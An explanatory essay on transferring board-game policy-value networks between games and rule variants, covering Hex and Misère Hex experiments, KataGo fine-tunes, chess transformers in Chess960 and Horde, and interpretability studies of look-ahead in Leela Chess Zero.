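In *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*, Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021) trained a network by self-play on one board game, moved it to another, and had it play against a network trained from scratch on the second game. They repeated this for many pairs of games, testing the moved network first without further training (zero-shot transfer) and then after further training under the new rules (fine-tuning). DeepMind's study of chess variants never put the classical network into a game with changed rules.

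### Matching the grids of two games

The games came from Ludii, a system that plays more than 500 board games from written descriptions of their rules. Ludii converts every position into a stack of grids. In Hex, where two players take turns placing stones, one grid shows the first player's stones and another shows the second player's. Other grids show whose turn it is and where the last two moves were made.

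The network's move output is also a stack of grids. A game in which players only place pieces needs three, for placing, passing and swapping sides. A game in which pieces move needs 51, because the single grid for placing becomes 49, one for each combination of horizontal and vertical distance. (Distances of three squares or more in the same direction count as one.)

To reuse a network, Soemers and colleagues first work out which grids of the two games contain the same kind of data. This is easy for the stones in Hex and Go. For games with several kinds of piece, they pair pieces that have the same name, and otherwise choose the piece whose rules have the most similar description. If grid $i$ of the old game matches grid $j$ of the new one, the first layer of the new network gets the weights

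$$\Theta_{\text{new}}(k,j)=\Theta_{\text{old}}(k,i)$$

for every output $k$ of that layer. A grid with no counterpart gets weights of zero in the zero-shot tests and untrained weights before fine-tuning. The last layer, which produces the moves, works the same way, and the layers in between stay as they were. Because the networks use only convolutions and global pooling, the same weights run on boards of any size.

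This matching does not take the games' rules into account. Soemers and colleagues call a transfer correct if the network's output would stay the same were the two games a single game written in two notations. A copied value network therefore still evaluates positions by the goal it learned in the original game, even if the new game has a different one.

Each network trained for 20 hours on 8 graphics cards and 80 processor cores, with 400 simulations per move. The test matches had 300 games per pair, with 800 simulations per move for both sides. The results evidently count a draw as half a win, since some correspond to half a game out of 300. The networks were small, with about 220,000 weights for Hex. Soemers and colleagues trained only one network from scratch for each game.

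### From small boards to large ones

In Hex, each player owns two opposite sides of the board and wins by connecting them with an unbroken chain of stones. One player always succeeds, so there are no draws. The table shows how often a network trained on one board, without further training, beat the network trained on the board where they played. The last column and row are for Misère Hex, in which a player who connects their own two sides loses.

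| Trained on | 7×7 | 9×9 | 11×11 | 13×13 | 19×19 | Misère 11×11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | – | 38.3% | 14.7% | 76.7% | 91.7% | 0% |
| 9×9 | 21.7% | – | 56.3% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 11×11 | 20.3% | 30.3% | – | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 13×13 | 4.7% | 0.7% | 0% | – | 100% | 0% |
| 19×19 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | – | 0% |
| Misère 11×11 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | – |

Networks trained on smaller boards beat the 19×19 network on its own board almost every time, probably mainly because the 19×19 network had learned so little. On a large board, each network evaluation takes more computation and games last longer, so a network gets through less training in 20 hours. Networks could learn the same skills with less computation on smaller boards. A 19×19 network with enough training would surely have done better than 0 percent.

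Transferring networks between board shapes was much harder. Soemers and colleagues trained networks on square and hexagonal boards for Breakthrough, a game in which players race a piece to the far side. No network won more than 2.7 percent of its games when transferred to the other shape. After 20 hours of fine-tuning, the same networks scored between 41 and 95 percent.

Across all the games, many fine-tuned networks scored near 50 percent and many others scored well above it. But they had trained for 40 hours, 20 on each game, and their opponents for only 20. A high score shows that starting from old weights beats starting from random ones if a trained network is already available, but not that 20 hours on another game help as much as 20 more hours on the target game.

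### The same moves with the goal inverted

Hex and Misère Hex have the same board, stones and legal moves, so every grid has a match and the whole network can be transferred. The games differ only in which player wins a finished game. All five networks trained on standard Hex lost all 300 of their games at Misère Hex, and the network trained on Misère Hex lost all its games at standard Hex.

These zeros are not very surprising, because a standard Hex network playing Misère Hex tries to complete a connection, which now loses, and its opponent has no reason to block it. The search used the new rules and could recognise a losing connection when it got close to one, but by then the network had spent the whole game building it. A score of zero is therefore weak evidence about how much of the network's knowledge is still useful.

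Fine-tuning is a better test of that. The table gives the results in both directions after 20 more hours of training. Soemers and colleagues also repeated the experiment after resetting the last layers before the policy and value outputs. They hoped this would make the policy more random and the games at the start of fine-tuning less biased.

| Standard board | Standard to Misère | With last layers reset | Misère to standard | With last layers reset |
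|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 56.7% | 87.3% | 47.7% | 47.0% |
| 9×9 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 39.0% | 37.7% |
| 11×11 | 98.3% | 93.0% | 45.3% | 41.0% |
| 13×13 | 57.3% | 73.3% | 100% | 100% |
| 19×19 | 3.3% | 0.7% | 21.7% | 84.0% |

The network from the 11×11 board went from 0 to 98.3 percent. Something it had learned about making connections must have helped it avoid them, presumably how to tell which groups of stones can still link up. A player needs to know this for either goal, but uses it in opposite ways.

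In the other direction, the Misère network scored 45.3 percent at standard Hex on the same board. This is within the margin of error of an even result, so its 20 hours of training on Misère Hex had neither helped nor hurt much. The 100 percent score on the 13×13 board is not impressive, because the 13×13 network was so weak that even the 7×7 network beat it without any training on the larger board.

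The 19×19 network is a clear case of negative transfer, in which a network trained from old weights plays worse than one trained from random weights. It won 3.3 percent of its games at Misère Hex, and 0.7 percent with its last layers reset. It had been weak to begin with and also had to adjust to a smaller board. But when Soemers and colleagues fine-tuned it for standard Hex on the same 11×11 board, it scored 44.7 percent, so it could adapt to the smaller board when the goal stayed the same.

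Soemers and colleagues found that resetting the last layers helped some networks a great deal and others not at all, with few major changes across all their games. If the learned goal were confined to those layers, resetting them should have helped consistently. But twenty hours may be enough to retrain the last layers whether or not they are reset, so the experiment can't show where in the network the goal is stored.

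### Why reversing the sign isn't enough

Since Misère Hex turns every win into a loss, it is tempting to keep the old network and reverse the sign of its value. Soemers and colleagues didn't try this, but simple algebra shows what would go wrong. Let $V(s)$ be the value of standard Hex for the player to move when both sides play perfectly, and let $s_a$ be the position after move $a$. The player picks the move that is worst for the opponent, so

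$$V(s)=\max_a\,[-V(s_a)]$$

The value $W$ of Misère Hex follows the same equation, with the final results reversed. Suppose $W$ were equal to $-V$ in every position. Putting $-V$ into the equation for $W$ gives

$$V(s)=\min_a\,[-V(s_a)]$$

Both equations can hold only if the best and worst moves have the same value. The reversed value is therefore correct when the player's choice makes no difference, for instance when only one cell is empty, and unreliable when the choice matters.

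If Black is to move and needs one more cell to connect, Black wins in standard Hex, and $V$ is +1. The reversed value of −1 would mean a certain loss in Misère Hex, but Black can play elsewhere while other cells are free, and will win if White runs out of safe moves first.

A real value network has a related fault. It has learned how games end when both sides try to connect, so its reversed output predicts who would lose if both sides kept doing so. The same problem arises in chess when the rules change to count a draw as a Black win, but here the old way of playing is the opposite of the right one.

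The policy needs changing too. In the example, it puts most of its probability on the missing cell whichever side is to move, because in standard Hex Black wins there and White has to block there. Now Black has to avoid the cell, and White wants to leave it open. A search with reversed values would probably avoid the cell for both sides, but it would then have to choose among perhaps 100 others using a policy that was never trained to rank them under the new rule. If it divided 800 simulations evenly among them, each would get 8, too few to look far ahead.

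Inverting the policy's probabilities as well would favour the moves least useful for connecting. Some of those may be good in Misère Hex, but they need not force the opponent to connect. Fine-tuning avoids all these problems because it produces new games in which both players search for the new goal.

### Diagonal Hex and games that end in ties

In Diagonal Hex, players still try to link two sides of the board, but stones on neighbouring cells don't count as connected. Two stones connect when the edge between two other cells runs from a corner of one stone's cell to a corner of the other's, so the winning patterns are different from those in standard Hex. Without further training, networks trained on Diagonal Hex won no games at standard Hex except on the 19×19 board, which had been learned poorly, where they won between 9 and 28 percent.

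Soemers and colleagues fine-tuned these networks twice. For the second set of runs, they adjusted the width of the hidden layers so that both players' networks would be the same size. The networks for Diagonal Hex and Hex already had the same number of weights, 222,464, so for these games the second set looks like a repeat of the first. The table gives both results for the larger boards.

| Diagonal Hex network | Hex 11×11 | Hex 13×13 | Hex 19×19 |
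|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 15.3%, 56.3% | 99.3%, 99.7% | 80.0%, 100% |
| 9×9 | 19.0%, 42.0% | 100%, 98.7% | 70.7%, 66.7% |
| 11×11 | 6.3%, 42.3% | 97.3%, 87.0% | 40.7%, 12.0% |
| 13×13 | 5.3%, 8.3% | 0%, 0% | 20.0%, 56.7% |
| 19×19 | 28.7%, 28.3% | 0%, 0% | 45.3%, 10.7% |

The paired runs show how much results depend on chance in training. One network scored 15.3 percent in the first run and 56.3 percent in the second, a gap far too wide for sampling error over 300 test games to explain. Most single results in the study, including those for Misère Hex, are therefore less reliable than their decimal places suggest. The four scores of zero on the 13×13 board are more convincing because they occurred in both runs, against an opponent that nearly every other network could beat.

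Soemers and colleagues suggest that such failures may occur because the rules for connecting are too different, or because ties are common in some versions of Diagonal Hex but impossible in Hex. A value network trained mostly on ties learns to output something close to 0 for every position. The search then has no basis for choosing one move over another, and its visit counts mostly repeat the policy it started with. Because the policy trains on those visit counts, it would learn very little from the first games after the switch.

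This fits the failures on the 13×13 board if the large Diagonal Hex boards were the ones with many ties, which the paper doesn't say. The 13×13 and 19×19 Diagonal Hex networks were also weak at their own game, losing all or nearly all of their games on their own boards to the networks from the 7×7, 9×9 and 11×11 boards. Weakness alone can't be the cause, because the 19×19 network for standard Hex was just as weak and still won 82.3 percent of its games against the same 13×13 opponent after fine-tuning. Ties can't explain the failure at Misère Hex, because Hex and Misère Hex always have a winner.

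Fine-tuning went better among games in which players try to make a line. A network trained on Gomoku (five in a row) scored 36.7 percent at Connect6, where players need six in a row and place two stones per turn, and 95 percent after fine-tuning. Even networks from Broken Line, which counts only diagonal lines, did well in most of these games. The win conditions differ in detail, but most of what a network learns about valuing long rows of its own stones applies to all of them.

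In the study, a network trained on Minishogi, which uses a 5×5 board, won 97 percent of its games at full shogi against a network trained on shogi, with no extra training. This result is less impressive than it looks, because the shogi network had evidently not learned much in its 20 hours of training. A network for Hasami Shogi, a game with a single kind of piece, also scored 52.7 percent against it.

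*General Board Game Concepts* (2021) concludes that transfer can do harm when two games differ in their goals or best strategies. It suggests predicting separately whether the policy, the value function or the learned features will carry over. The Hex results support that approach. Features that detect connections seem to have remained useful after the goal was inverted, while the value and policy built on them favored the wrong positions and moves.

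### Networks adapted by KataGo's users

KataGo's users have fine-tuned networks that are far stronger than those in the Soemers study. The *Extra Networks* page on KataGo's training site collects the results. Its descriptions are developers' reports, mostly without numbers, and none is a controlled test against a network trained from scratch.

Kill-all Go changes the goal the most. Black starts with 17 to 20 stones, or with stones along the whole edge, and has to keep the entire board. White wins by making one living group anywhere. The developer hzyhhzy fine-tuned a KataGo network for this game in October 2024 and changed the program's code to match.

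The network should also work in the ordinary program, but only if the user sets komi to 20. The modified program encodes its inputs differently, and at that setting the ordinary program happens to supply the values this network needs. A komi of 20 is far below the recommended komi for a game in which White only has to keep one group alive, which is about 78.5 on a 9×9 board and would be close to 360 on a full-size board.

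The scoring code still adds the 20 points to White's score. Suppose White makes a living group worth 15 points. White has won at kill-all Go, and the network should evaluate the position that way. But if both players pass, the ordinary code counts 346 points for Black against 15 plus 20 for White, and records a Black win by 311. The search then averages the network's kill-all evaluations with the code's ordinary results. The site warns that scoring goes wrong in variations with passes and recommends the modified program.

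Users have gone further with other rules. In Capture Go, the first player to capture a set number of stones wins and nobody may pass. *Recent Releases of katagomo*, by hzyhhzy, describes a network from May 2025 for targets of up to five stones, made by transfer learning from an official KataGo network. The notes also include a network for Nogo, where the first player to capture a stone loses. When the Capture Go target is one stone, the two games have opposite win conditions, like Hex and Misère Hex. The notes contain no comparison of networks transferred between the two games, which would be informative.

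Low training costs may be one reason nobody has tried this. In *katagomo*, hzyhhzy estimates that training a modified KataGo to a top level probably costs less than 50 dollars for almost any board game. Its finished games include AntiGomoku, in which the first player to connect five loses. At that price, training from scratch is an easy choice for a small game, though it wouldn't be for full-size Go, where KataGo has trained for years.

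### Forgetting other board sizes

Fine-tuning can also make a network lose skills. In 2023, KataGo's developers trained a network for a few months on only 9×9 positions and used it for their 9×9 opening book. It became one of the strongest networks for that size. On KataGo's site, the developers warn against using it on any other board, because it "will have forgotten how to evaluate other sizes accurately".

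Nothing in the training loss prevents this. The loss is averaged over the positions in the training data, so if all of them are 9×9, a weight change that slightly improves 9×9 play lowers the loss even if it ruins 19×19 play. KataGo's main networks avoid the problem by training on many board sizes at once. The same thing should happen when the goal changes. A network fine-tuned only on Misère Hex would presumably lose its ability to play standard Hex, but Soemers and colleagues don't report testing fine-tuned networks on their original game.

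Networks without such narrow training can often handle board sizes they weren't trained on. A KataGo test run from December 2020 used rectangular boards of up to 15×15. According to the site, the resulting network will probably be weak on 19×19 by the standards of Go programs, but may still be very strong compared with human amateurs.

Reports conflict on how well KataGo's networks play on boards larger than 19×19. KataGo's documentation states that networks from the 2020 run, which trained on sizes from 7×7 to 19×19, play at a high level on boards "in the 20s and 30s" with no additional training. The training site, which is more recent, says the official networks start to behave nonsensically when the sides are in the 30s. It compares them with M2, a network that the user Friday9i fine-tuned for months on large boards and released in May 2025. M2 should be many hundreds of Elo points stronger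 than the official networks in the high 20s and win virtually every game in the 30s.

The later report seems more reliable because it used an opponent that could expose the mistakes. No such opponent existed in 2020, and a network can look strong on a 35×35 board when there is nothing better to compare it with. M2 started from official weights, so the obstacle was what those weights had learned, not a limit on the board size this kind of network can handle. Even M2 may be unreliable at details such as filling the last neutral points once the board's sides reach the high 30s.

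A larger board doesn't change the local fighting in Go, but it changes how local results add up to a final score. It therefore makes sense that the networks stay good for a while and then fail.

### Chess networks in unfamiliar positions

Tests of chess networks have mostly used Chess960, which shuffles the starting pieces so that memorised openings are useless but keeps checkmate as the goal. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) tested a small transformer that was trained on positions evaluated by Stockfish and played without search. It had a blitz rating of 2054 on Lichess in ordinary chess, but only 1539 in Chess960 against other programs.

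Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a larger network of the same type, with 270 million weights, to imitate Stockfish's best moves on about 528 million positions. They removed all positions with extra pieces from promotion, then tested the network on such positions. On boards with up to 15 knights and 4 rooks, 90.2 percent of its moves were legal, though nothing restricted it to legal moves. Its moves matched Stockfish's first choice only 2 percent of the time. The network's grasp of how pieces move carried over to the new positions much better than its ability to choose good moves.

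In a tournament of ordinary chess, the network finished between Stockfish's strength levels 2 and 3. In Chess960 it finished between levels 0 and 1. But on Lichess its Chess960 rating was 1571, close to its ordinary bullet chess rating of 1550. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human opponents also lose the benefit of their memorised openings in Chess960, whereas Stockfish searches for the best move in both games. The large drop in the earlier study is consistent with this, since it was measured in games against programs.

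Only the test with Horde changed the win condition. In this variant White has 36 pawns and no king. White still wins by checkmate, but Black wins by capturing every white piece. The network, which had not been trained on Horde, played 250 games with each colour against five levels of Fairy-Stockfish and finished last. It won 31 games as White. The paper's text gives 76 wins as Black, but its results table implies 45, which would make 76 the total for both colours.

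The network won 45 of 250 games, more than might be expected with the wrong goal, and 21 of those wins came against the weakest opponent. Mészáros and colleagues write that the network plays better with a new goal from a normal starting position than with the usual goal and 36 pawns. The comparison slightly favors the new goal, because Black has a small advantage in Horde, winning 52 percent of games on Lichess.

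It is also unclear whether the network adapted at all, since it received no information about the new goal and its weights didn't change. Capturing undefended pieces is generally good play in ordinary chess, and in Horde it leads directly to a Black win. As in the line games, what the network learned for the old goal happens to serve the new one. Antichess, in which a player has to lose all their pieces, would be the harder test and the closer equivalent of Misère Hex, but Mészáros and colleagues didn't include it. Their network also had neither a value output nor a search, so the results can't show what an AlphaZero-style program would achieve with old weights and new scoring code.

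### Look-ahead inside Leela's network

How well a network could serve a new goal depends partly on what it computes internally. If it works out future moves, some of that computation might still be useful under the new goal, and the proposal to retarget an AI's search relies on this possibility. Many of the network's habits would become useless if its policy were only a collection of them.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for internal look-ahead mechanisms in the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, used without its search. The network is a transformer with 109 million weights that processes each of the 64 squares separately and passes information between them through attention heads. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one didn't. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight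 on g6, a pawn captures it, and a rook gives checkmate on h4.

They tested whether the network uses the later rook move when it chooses the knight move. They altered the board slightly so that the sacrifice no longer worked, then copied the network's internal numbers for a single square from the altered position into the original one. If this makes the network less likely to choose the right move, that square held information the network needed. In layer 10, copying the target square of the third move (h4 in the example) reduced the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, equivalent to a fall in probability from 50 to 13 percent. Copying the most important of the squares with no special role reduced the log odds by 0.55.

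They also found an attention head that passes information from the target square of the third move back to that of the first. Removing one of the roughly 1.5 million numbers in the network's attention patterns reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A simple classifier predicted the third move's target square from the network's internal numbers with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for a network with random weights. The evidence for look-ahead is strong, but it covers only one line of play in each position, and only difficult tactical positions that the network gets right.

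*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves. The effects grew weaker with distance, and the seventh move appears to be near the limit. In puzzles with two good lines, damaging the squares of one line often made the network choose the other, so it seems to consider alternatives.

Some of the network components these studies found should remain useful under a new win condition. Jenner and colleagues identified 78 attention heads, out of 360, whose patterns match the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. These would be just as useful if stalemate counted as a win, although the knight heads would be wrong in a variant where knights moved differently. Other components are tied to checkmate. Cruz found that some heads behave differently when a checkmate is near. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level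 Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) split a newer Leela network into thousands of simpler components and found one in the second layer that usually responds to squares where the enemy queen threatens mate. If the win condition is present that early, replacing only the last layers would not remove it.

Look-ahead also doesn't always decide the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read out the same network's preferred move after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, the network had the right move at a middle layer but output a different one. The look-ahead was working normally in these positions, but the last layers replaced sacrifices and other forcing moves with quieter ones. Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to a learned preference for safety, which is sensible in most games.

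Researchers changed the network's activations during play to reduce the weight it gave to the opponent's threats. With this change at layer 13, the network solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles whose solutions it had previously found and then dropped. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had solved before.

This comes closest to changing a trained chess network's goal without retraining it, but the goal is still checkmate and only the way the network pursues it changes. Jenner, Cruz and Lin and their colleagues all used ordinary chess too. An experiment could apply the same methods to positions where a player can force stalemate but not mate. If Leela's network already represents the stalemating line internally, a little fine-tuning might be enough to make it favor that line under the new rule. If it drops such lines early because they only draw, the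 look-ahead itself would have to be retrained.
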